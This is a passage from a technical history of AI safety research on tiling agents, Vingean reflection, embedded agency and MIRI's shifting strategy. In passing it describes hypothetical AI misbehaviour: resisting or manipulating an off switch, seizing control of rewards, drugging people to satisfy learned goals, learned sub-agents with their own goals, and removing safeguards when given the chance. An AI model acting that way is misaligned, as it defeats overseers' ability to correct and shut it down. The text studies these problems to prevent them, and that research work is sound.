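However, the theorem covers only alternatives whose actions the agent can work out in advance. B therefore cannot respond to what it observes or to the inductor's prices, and is little more than a fixed list of actions. This leaves out the original problem of how to approve a successor too clever for its parent to predict.

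Step 3 also assumes that the agent gives the same value to "whatever I will do" as to the specific action it will choose. This assumption fails in an environment that simulates the agent, penalizes the action it takes and rewards the other one. The agent expects a utility of 0 from acting as it normally does. But it cannot predict which action it will take, so it expects 0.5 from each specific action. If the environment goes on simulating the old program after a rewrite, the agent has a good reason to replace itself.

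The assumption must hold even after B has chosen the last few actions, which the agent might never have chosen itself. With two possible actions a day, twenty days allow more than a million histories, and the agent has to value its own behavior correctly after every one. The theorem assumes, without proving it, that the agent manages this for a fixed number of days, and the assumption fails in some environments. If the period grows over time, new histories keep appearing, each may take longer to learn than the last, and the agent may never be accurate about all of them at once. Such an agent could be sure that steady swimming would get it to a distant island and still stay on shore, because it was not sure that it would keep swimming.

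A related difficulty is that if the agent remembers only its last few actions, the theorem covers only about that many days. An agent has less reason to defer to its later self if that self will have forgotten something the agent knows now.

The utility formula lets the agent calculate what a different past action would have achieved, so it gets feedback on choices it never made. But the formula depends only on actions, which leaves out environments that respond to predictions of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a small prize. An agent that learns by recalculating past rounds treats the contents of the closed box as fixed. It always finds that taking both boxes would have won more, so it learns to take both, and a good predictor leaves the closed box empty.

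Without such a formula, the agent could estimate an action's value by supposing that it takes the action and asking what it would then expect. This becomes unreliable for long sequences of actions. If ten choices are each equally likely to go either way, any particular sequence has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The calculation divides by this probability, so an error of 0.0005 in the number being divided becomes an error of about 0.5 in the answer. The self-trust that logical induction provides does not remove this difficulty, because the estimates go wrong before the agent consults its later self.

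### Estimates from arguments without proof

Christiano's probabilistic logic started this line of work in 2012, and he returned to reasoning without proof ten years later. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked how to formalize the rough arguments that mathematicians use to make good guesses.

For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)². Anyone who notices that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime should revise this estimate. The known corrections raise it by about 30%. A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. A logical inductor would not respond to the argument about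 primes immediately, but it could learn to rely on similar arguments after they had led to accurate predictions.

An estimator that trusts itself would treat learning that a good argument for X exists as a reason to believe X, even before anyone finds the argument. Christiano and colleagues thought an estimator could plausibly trust itself this way and that Löb's theorem did not seem to apply. The estimator would treat the argument's existence as evidence, which later arguments could outweigh. It would not have to give a high probability to the statement "if a good argument for X exists, then X".

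They also described a possible use for this trust. Standard set theory has infinitely many axioms. It can prove that any finite set of them is consistent, and also that such a proof exists for every finite set. But by Gödel's theorem, if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that all its axioms together are consistent. An estimator that accepted the existence of an argument as evidence could conclude that each finite set is almost surely consistent, and therefore that set theory is too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had wanted their agents to make a similar step, from "every case has a proof" to the general statement.

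However, the 2022 paper does not claim a result comparable to the self-trust theorem. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met even their six basic requirements, one of which was that the estimate for a sum equal the sum of the estimates for its parts. They called this part of the paper speculation and advised most readers to skip it. The self-trust they described is also about arguments and estimates, so an agent that used such an estimator would still need a separate reason to trust its successor's choices.

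## Embedded agency and the end of the program at MIRI, 2016–2024

In 2016, the year of the logical induction paper, MIRI made self-trust a lower priority. The problem returned in 2018 as a topic within embedded agency, the broader study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. By mid-2024, MIRI had parted with the team that worked on it.

### The talk and the second agenda

On May 5, 2016, Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford University about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. His running example was a robot whose only goal is to fill a cauldron. Nobody knew how to make such a robot avoid side effects, or how to give it an off switch that it would neither disable nor trick people into pressing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, called these problems "wide-open". He said there had been progress on an older problem, how to keep an AI's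 goals stable when it modifies itself.

He introduced it with the example of Gandhi, who does not want anyone to commit murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because taking it would lead to more murders. An agent with any other goal has a similar reason to keep that goal when it rewrites itself. The challenge is to write down an agent that does so. This is easy for a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which can check its successor by running through every possible game. An agent cannot check a smarter successor this way, so he turned to Vingean reflection.

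In the talk's reading list, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky recommends the January 2015 report on Vingean reflection as the most current overview of this work. The newest paper he cites on the subject is by Fallenstein and Kumar, also from 2015.

The day before the talk, MIRI (2016) had announced a second research agenda. Simple methods based on neural networks were proving surprisingly powerful, so the new agenda focused on how to make advanced AI safe if it resembled the machine learning systems of the time. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of MIRI's team, would spend most of the next year on it.

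The agenda lists eight problems, none of them about an agent that approves its own successor. One is how a system can notice that its training data leave a question open. For example, a system that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty fields only on sunny ones should ask for help when it sees a tank in sunshine. The problem closest to approving a successor is how to train a system that writes stories to add a report that helps a person judge them, for example by revealing plagiarism. As in Vingean reflection, the judge may be less capable than the system, but here the judge is a person and does not need a proof.

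In MIRI's strategy update of August 5, 2016, Soares wrote that Vingean reflection was now a lower priority, partly because he was less confident that any easy results remained unless logical uncertainty or decision theory advanced first. He saw no major theoretical breakthrough on the problem since Fallenstein's 2012 polymorphism method. From the work on reflection in HOL, MIRI had mostly learned about the practical difficulties of implementing such ideas. Research on logical uncertainty and decision theory, by contrast, had progressed steadily.

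### Agents inside the world

In March 2018, Scott Garrabrant sorted MIRI's alignment research into five categories (MIRI, *2018 research plans and predictions*, 2018). He and Abram Demski covered four of them in an illustrated survey that they published that autumn and later turned into a paper. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller, and he can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, is smaller than her world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

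Existing theories of rational agents mostly describe Alexei. AIXI, for instance, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei, and they divided the problems she faces into four areas.

The first is decision theory. Alexei can compare what each button does. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and if she can predict it, she faces the problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda of judging actions she will not take. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong with an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5,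 and if I take the $10, I get nothing". Then:

1. Suppose P has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. A conditional with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent's theory can prove this last statement, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, leaving the larger bill. Löb's theorem also keeps an agent from approving a good successor in the tiling problem.

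The second area is how Emmy can model a world larger than herself. The standard Bayesian method starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. It works well if the true world is on the list, but a full description of Emmy's world does not fit in her head. This area also includes logical uncertainty.

This difficulty leads to the problem of self-trust. Bayesian updating is the main known way to ensure that an agent's actions on Monday do not work against its actions on Tuesday. An agent that has to learn in some other way may come into conflict with its later self. Demski and Garrabrant's third area, robust delegation, is the problem of avoiding such conflicts and, more generally, of building trustworthy successors.

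The fourth, subsystem alignment, concerns conflicts within a single agent. Someone who searches through many programs for one that is good at making pizza may find a program whose only goal is kneading dough. It does well in the tests but may not act as intended once circumstances change.

### Robust delegation

Demski and Garrabrant describe an initial agent that decides exactly what its successor will be like, and a successor that is much more intelligent. They treat three cases as forms of one problem:

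- A person builds an AI system to help with the person's goals.
- An agent tries to make sure that it can trust its own future selves, which is the tiling problem.
- An AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself, which still has to be trustworthy and helpful.

Delegating to a successor is difficult partly because an agent may not be able to state its own goals exactly, and partly because delegation is pointless unless the successor can act on knowledge and skills that the agent lacks.

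Emmy's future self is part of her environment, as in the naturalistic principle of the tiling paper, so for her, building a successor is not fundamentally different from staying the same over time.

Vingean reflection takes up about one page of the survey. A driver going to a new city plans a route but not every step, and trusts her later self to work out the rest. A theory of this trust has to avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing results covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that accept any outcome above some threshold.

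Updateless decision theory prevents an agent from later disagreeing with itself by having it fix its whole policy in advance, but this leaves the hardest decision to the least capable version of the agent. With ten possible observations and two possible actions, an agent that waits for its observation chooses between two actions, while an agent that decides beforehand chooses among 1,024 policies.

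The rest of the discussion concerns goals. When an agent can't state exactly what it wants, its successor has to pursue an approximation, and by Goodhart's law a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. Players chosen by height alone usually play less well than their height suggested. A measure that works for ordinary plans may fail completely for extreme ones. Changing a measure that is only correlated with the goal may not affect the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Finally, another agent may deliberately manipulate the measure.

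One proposed remedy for extreme plans is Taylor's quantilizer. It picks a plan at random from the top-scoring 1%, say, of a trusted collection whose scores are only slightly wrong on average. Even if all the error is in that 1%, the average error there is at most 100 times the average for the whole collection, so the designer can limit the risk. Although this design has nothing to do with formal proof, Demski and Garrabrant apply the tiling test to it and point out that it probably doesn't tile. A quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that hold back in the same way, so the safeguard could disappear the first time the agent rewrites itself.

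A successor could also try to learn its predecessor's goals. An agent that learns them from rewards, as AIXI does, would try to seize control of the rewards. Daniel Dewey had proposed an agent that instead judges every plan by its current estimate of what is valuable. Such an agent sees no value in doing so, for much the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. But if it is supposed to learn what people want, it might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug, since that goal is easy to satisfy.

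Even a well-meaning successor is in a difficult position, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to that of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's beliefs may make no sense, and the adult can make it seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way. Demski and Garrabrant also list related problems, including corrigibility, or getting a successor to accept correction.

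The new frame changed what a solution would have to do. In the 2013 tiling paper, parent and successor shared an exactly stated goal, and the parent only had to prove that the successor would achieve it. A complete answer to the Löbian obstacle would now settle one part of robust delegation but leave open how the successor learns the goal. The problem also no longer depended on agents that act only on proof, the critics' main target, because any agent that learns has to rely on its later self. But the survey is informal and contains no new theorem about trust. Researchers could check a proposed solution to the Löb problem, but most of robust delegation was not yet precise enough for that.

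### Unpublished research

While Demski and Garrabrant were developing this view, MIRI put much of its effort into other work. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to think human-level AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. *2017 in Review* (2018) reports that MIRI began research that year that relied more on experiments with code, though an expanded version of the Agent Foundations agenda remained a major focus.

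*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), published on November 22, described the new research only in outline. MIRI was looking for a basis for AI other than gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, because it expected systems built that way to be too opaque to make safe. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who had done much of the work on tiling. From then on, MIRI would keep most results private unless it decided to release them.

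One reason was that a better understanding of AI might also help people build more powerful systems. Soares compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors and does not make computers faster, so publishing it is harmless, whereas probability theory eventually contributed to modern machine learning. He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a new idea would resemble. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought for this reason, and reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty raising money.

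In the same post, Soares wrote that while working mainly on the new research, he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version" of the tiling problem. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In a fundraising post, MIRI ranked this forthcoming paper above several recent results in agent foundations. But the paper does not appear among the public work that MIRI highlighted in 2020, or in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts that runs into 2025. Soares's remark does not describe how the solution works or which kinds of successor it covers, so it is weak evidence that the problem was solved.

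On December 21, 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the problem was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but progress was too slow given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive.

This verdict applied to the newer research, not to agent foundations, which continued. The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism addresses another of Emmy's problems, how to reason when the true world may not be among the possibilities the agent can consider.

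### The turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size. In October 2023, it announced a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and said that technical research was no longer its top priority (MIRI, 2023).

Bourgon set out the new strategy on January 4, 2024. MIRI's main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans (MIRI, 2024). It considered researchers very unlikely to solve alignment in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected.

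Not everyone agreed. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, wrote in a note to the announcement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to support regulation. A reader argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence about whether the problem was solvable. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it.

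On June 14, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both.

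One commenter on the newsletter asked why an organization that wanted a pause in AI development would stop supporting research that could use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. Another commenter first thought the decision was a serious mistake, but after talking with the team concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work.

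That December, a member of MIRI's communications team, commenting on a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said its research program consisted of a new technical AI governance group and "some alignment research (though much less than before)". A year later, a reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal asked for a concrete list of its outputs, since it had kept so much of its work private, a drawback that was among those Soares had foreseen. At the start of 2026, MIRI was mainly a policy and communications organization, and people outside it were continuing the tiling research.

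### Why tiling lost its central place

In his August 2016 update, Soares gave the most direct explanation for MIRI's reduced work on Vingean reflection, which was a lack of progress. MIRI gave the rise of deep learning as its reason for starting the machine learning agenda that year, but Soares did not give it as a reason for the reduction. Short timelines became prominent in MIRI's explanations from 2017 on, and by 2024 they were the main reason it ended support for all agent foundations work, including tiling.

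The order of these statements suggests that MIRI stopped prioritizing tiling before it lost hope in the wider field. Tiling probably stalled for a technical reason. Soares thought it might have to wait for progress in logical uncertainty and decision theory. Logical induction soon brought a major advance in logical uncertainty, but it left open how an agent can trust its later choices, and decision theory still lacked a piece needed to answer that. Nobody at MIRI gave this as the reason for not returning to the problem after 2016, and the policy of keeping results private makes it hard to know how much work on tiling continued.

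Demski did not share the leaders' pessimism. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), posted on August 8, 2024, he wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" his team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Secret research had left him burned out. He thought secrecy slowed the work by removing feedback, and he had never been sure what would happen if MIRI found something good enough. He planned to work more openly, and he called tiling his main research program. He wanted to know when an AI system that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe, and when people can justifiably trust an AI.

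## The return to tiling since 2024

On November 1, 2024, within three months of announcing that MIRI had closed his team, Demski posted *Seeking Collaborators* to recruit people for new work on tiling. They would join him for about 10 hours a week through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. He knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling in the past and was still doing so.

### When one agent chooses to modify another

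The agents of 2013 had to prove that a successor would act well. Demski asked more broadly when one agent will choose to modify another, if it has the chance. The two are usually the same agent at different times. A set of properties tiles if agents with those properties will not modify themselves in ways that remove them. One agent *trusts* another if it would rather not modify it. These definitions don't require proof, so they also apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

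Demski gave four reasons to study the question:

- **AI systems and their later versions.** Developers want to know when a system will keep the properties that make it safe.
- **People and AI systems.** People want to know when they can justifiably trust an AI. If they built one according to a particular proposal, would they later wish they had built it differently?
- **AI systems and people.** An AI that trusts people in this sense has no wish to interfere with their decisions, even a decision to shut it down. This is one way to model corrigibility.
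- **Rationality.** A decision theory that recommends switching to another decision theory is in a sense inconsistent. Demski thought this test ruled out most existing theories.

Tiling matters even to developers who never plan to let an AI rewrite itself. Demski argued that if the AI would remove its safeguards given the chance, its developers are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never gets the chance.

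He thought that tiling was perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, but that its theorems were far from giving developers useful advice. He thought even a complete solution for agents with logical uncertainty might teach people little about when to trust an AI, because it might assume that the AI's values were already fixed. His longer-term plans therefore included AI systems that serve people who are unsure of their own values, or several people who disagree.

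One commenter doubted that addressing the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty, since designers could keep the top level of a learning algorithm fixed and still let the system it produces become very powerful. The commenter thought that deep learning already worked this way, and that such systems might be easier to show to be safe. The suggestion resembles the fixed boundary in Yudkowsky's 2004 patch.

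Demski answered that he had also lost interest in the Löbian approach. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough, and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also preferred proving certain safety properties of a system as a whole to proving that each of its actions is safe. But he did not think a fixed top level would be enough, because if nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains an agent with its own opinions about self-improvement. The commenter replied that good guarantees for the whole system would also contain any agents inside it. That may be true, but keeping the training algorithm fixed does not provide those guarantees, so someone would still have to find them.

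### Updateless agents

Hanna Gabor, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport joined the project, which ran from January to April 2025. Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors of a paper Demski had drafted in 2024. The three described the results in *Understanding Trust*, dated March 11, 2025, as mathematical sketches. The results concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009.

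UDT is a natural candidate for tiling because it already does what other agents would want to commit themselves to doing. Suppose that Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, because paying can now only lose it money. Before the flip, such an agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. A UDT agent evaluates its choice using its prior beliefs, so it pays without rewriting itself.

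In UDT 1.0, the original version of UDT, the agent chooses an action separately for each observation, based on how well things would go if it took that action whenever it saw that observation. In the later version, UDT 1.1, the agent compares complete policies and adopts the best.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport add self-modifying actions to this setup. Each one forces the agent to take certain actions in response to certain other observations. Each also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to use the iron and leave the circuits alone.

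Every tiling theorem needs a fairness assumption, because a world could otherwise punish agents for staying the same. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. For UDT 1.1, the paper assumes that only outward behavior affects utility. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

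This theorem is easy to prove because the agent settles everything in one calculation. No later self makes its own decisions, so the agent doesn't need to trust a later self. But a powerful agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. UDT 1.0 is closer to this because it chooses one action while uncertain about its other actions.

That uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent will press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second, though it always knows which press it is making. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, then pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. But if it could press green the first time and rewire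 itself to press green the second time, it would do so, because it would be sure of $10.

The paper's simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by assuming that if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own. Self-trust follows in a few lines, but Demski and his coauthors were dissatisfied with the result. The agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it believes its decisions are good, and it does not reason about how it makes them.

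### The main theorem and its weakest assumption

Their third theorem requires the agent to reason about its own decision rule. For example, a delivery robot will choose between a bridge and a tunnel tomorrow. It estimates that the bridge will earn it $6 and the tunnel $4. Today it can leave its circuits alone or solder them so that it has to take the bridge. Nothing else it does today affects its earnings.

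The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A rewrite changes the agent's response to just one other observation, and it cannot force another rewrite.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Making a rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then taking the forced action anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) The agent expects that if its later action is whichever one its calculation ranks best, the result will be at least as good as the best specific plan it can name.
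- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combined plan. This excludes cases like the two buttons.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action this will produce.

With these assumptions, the robot can reason as follows:

1. Soldering my circuits to force the bridge is worth as much as pretending to solder them and then taking the bridge, which is $6. (Fairness)
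2. No specific plan for today and tomorrow is worth more than $6.
3. If I leave my circuits alone today, and tomorrow take the route that belongs to the best combined plan, I expect at least $6. (Faith in joint argmax)
4. That route is also the one that looks best when I consider tomorrow by itself. (Coordination)
5. I will take that route, because that is how I make decisions. (Knowledge of the procedure)
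6. So leaving my circuits alone is worth at least $6, and soldering them gains me nothing.

The robot relies on a general description of how it will choose, as Vingean reflection requires, and it does not need to know that it will choose the bridge.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose the robot thinks its own calculation is equally likely to rank the bridge or the tunnel first. Then it expects ½ × $6 + ½ × $4 = $5 from leaving the decision to its later self, and soldering looks $1 better. The assumption of faith rules this out. Demski and his coauthors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate of its later choice must be as good as if it knew that choice.

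An agent with a coherent prior and logical omniscience, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows, would have no such doubts about a calculation. The theorem therefore works best for agents that have little need for it, since, as Demski had pointed out in *Seeking Collaborators*, trust is easy for an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do.

The limit on self-modification is also severe, because a successor worth building would differ from its parent in more than one response. Demski and his coauthors expect that a better theorem could relax this limit considerably, but they doubt it could remove the limit for agents that learn from experience, because an agent that changes itself permanently will not have seen all the consequences of the change at any finite time.

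The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, and ordinary probability theory provides no way to do this. Christiano's 2012 probabilistic logic allows this, but no computer could run it.

### Agents with limited time to think

Replacing the ideal prior with a logical inductor would address these weaknesses more realistically, but UDT makes this difficult. A UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent might always follow plans that made sense to it only before it had done any reasoning.

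*Understanding Trust* uses a variation on Omega's game to show what the agent should do instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent watches Omega flip it several times for practice. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing these particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11, where the average loss equals the average gain. If Omega instead averages over what the agent would do after every possible sequence of practice flips, the agent should pay regardless of which flips it saw.

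A UDT agent acts on new information unless it has a reason not to, such as the presence of a predictor that ignores the information. Demski and his coauthors want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way. If it discovers a mistake in its early beliefs, it should normally act on the discovery, but they do not yet know how to guarantee this.

One difficulty is defining what such an agent observes, because its beliefs change as it thinks, even if its sensors detect nothing new. A policy therefore has to specify an action for every complete set of beliefs. But a statement that lists all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any statement the inductor has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for these long statements. The paper conjectures that a few more rules would lead to tiling theorems that are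 more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

Demski's next paper, "Communication & Trust", improved a different part of the model. The earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class and assumed that they always work. In the new paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the single rule for all actions that Yudkowsky had wanted in 2012. In his January 2026 post *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski called the paper an incremental advance.

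*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is another author's attempt to weaken the assumption of faith. The paper is anonymous and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025. It allows the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount, like the robot that expects $5 instead of $6. The other steps of the proof don't enlarge this error, so in the robot's case a rewrite can look at most $1 better than leaving the circuits alone.

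The agent then faces the same decisions repeatedly. It keeps testing simple strategies and follows those that yield the predicted rewards. The paper argues that the agent's average error approaches zero, and so does the average advantage it sees in modifying itself.

One version of the argument assumes that a single action today is best whatever the agent does tomorrow, and that the agent's choices on the two days are independent. Its proof appears to have a gap. It relies on a lemma that covers only events that keep a positive probability in the long run, but the agent ends up certain which action it will take. The lemma therefore does not cover the actions the agent will not take, though the proof needs it to.

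Another version avoids this step by having the agent try every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often. The agent never has to try an irreversible rewrite because, under fairness, the rewrite has the same value as pretending to make it and then taking the action it would force. This version requires a world where the agent can repeat its decisions and each combination's average reward stays constant. Although the average error approaches zero, the agent can still make occasional mistakes, and a single mistaken rewrite could be permanent. The argument covers only a later self that uses the same inductor, and the paper leaves open what happens if the successor has its own.

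### The offer of chocolate

Demski had moved on from formal proof, but other people found simpler ways to study the problem with it. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which a computer program gets one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program. Do you accept it as your successor?

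A program wins if it accepts chocolate, every successor it accepts also accepts chocolate, and so on for every successor those accept. Slepnev lets the programs query an oracle that determines whether a statement is provable in Peano arithmetic.

A program that takes the chocolate and refuses every successor wins, and so does one that accepts only exact copies of itself, but neither can improve. A program that accepts successors when Peano arithmetic proves that they are winners also wins, but it cannot accept itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

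Slepnev first tried a weaker test. Program X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X passes its own test trivially. Unfortunately, so does everything else:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".
2. Then X accepts Y.
3. A winner accepts only winners. So if X is a winner, then Y is a winner.

This shows that if the statement in line 1 is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable whatever program Y is. X accepts programs that refuse chocolate, so it loses.

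The repair is to count the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. The Löbian argument no longer works, because if X accepts Y and cannot lose within ten steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within nine.

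X still accepts itself, since it cannot lose in fewer steps than itself, and it accepts every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner. X also wins, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths. It takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step, and therefore neither can any successor it accepts. This means X cannot lose in two steps, so neither can its successors, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. Slepnev wondered whether this was related to Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. Both methods keep track of a number of safe steps, but Slepnev's needs no unspecified constant.

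Wei Dai suggested a variant that accepts Y after proving that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept. It resembles his 2012 proposal for Quirrell's game. Slepnev found a program that passes the step-counting test but fails Wei Dai's.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor used the same game in *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025). His first bot takes the chocolate, and accepts a successor if a theory T proves that the successor is *good*, meaning that no chain of successors starting from it leads to a refusal of chocolate.

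This bot cannot prove itself good. To do so, it would need T to prove that any program T proves good is good. For a program that provably refuses chocolate, T would in effect be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Payor changed the definition of "good" and left the rest of the design alone:

**A program is good if it takes the chocolate and T *proves* that every successor it accepts is good.**

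The word "good" appears on both sides, but the second time it is inside a statement about proofs, so Gödel's coding makes the definition legitimate. The bot can now reason about itself:

1. I take the chocolate.
2. I accept a successor only if T proves that it is good.
3. So T proves that every successor I accept is good.
4. Therefore I am good.

Line 3 just repeats line 2. The old definition required a step from "T proves that my successor is good" to "my successor is good", which the new one omits. Payor explains that the bot tries to show in advance only that a proof will exist whenever it accepts a successor, not that all future proofs are trustworthy. He noted that a forum user named Giles had suggested the same idea 13 years earlier.

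An outside observer who believes that T proves only truths can infer, one successor at a time, that each proved statement is true, and conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. The bot itself cannot make this inference, and like the agents in Weaver's 2013 system, it acts on a weaker claim than the one its designers care about.

Payor asked whether he had only found a complicated form of quining. Slepnev had run into a similar problem in *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*. His agent passed many tests through a roundabout form of quining, and he could not say which principle would rule it out. Payor's bot does better than a program that recognizes only its own code, because it accepts every successor that his first bot would have accepted, as well as the first bot itself.

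A commenter worried that a self-referential definition might have many solutions, in which case the bot would trust only bots that used the same solution. The commenter withdrew the objection because all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

The bot still rejects some harmless successors. For example, it rejects a program that accepts its own successor after proving that a *proof exists* that the successor is good. To approve this program, the bot would have to infer in T that whatever T proves to be provable is provable, which is again a form of self-trust. Payor called his change "quite brittle" because it works only when the successor searches for proofs at exactly the right point.

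Payor's definition avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it also allows the procrastination paradox for some goals. Every program must take the chocolate for itself. If the goal is instead that somebody eventually presses a button, an agent can be called good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves good. An agent that always hands over to an exact copy is then good if and only if T proves that it is good. The statement that it is good is therefore Henkin's sentence, which Löb showed to be provable, so the agent counts as good even though neither it nor any of its copies ever presses the button.

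### Giving up self-knowledge instead

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* tries another way to block Löb's theorem, which is to deny one of the three conditions in its proof. The most common logic of knowledge includes the axiom "if I know X, then X is true", which has the same form as the soundness schema. The logic also implies that whoever knows X knows that they know it, which is the third Löb condition. Ahrenbach found that these together make the logic inconsistent when it allows self-referring sentences. In the standard logic of belief, the inconsistency comes from assuming that an agent never believes a contradiction.

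Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that knowledge is true but replaces the third condition with a weaker one, such as that an agent believes X only if it considers it possible that it knows X. In his logics, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it.

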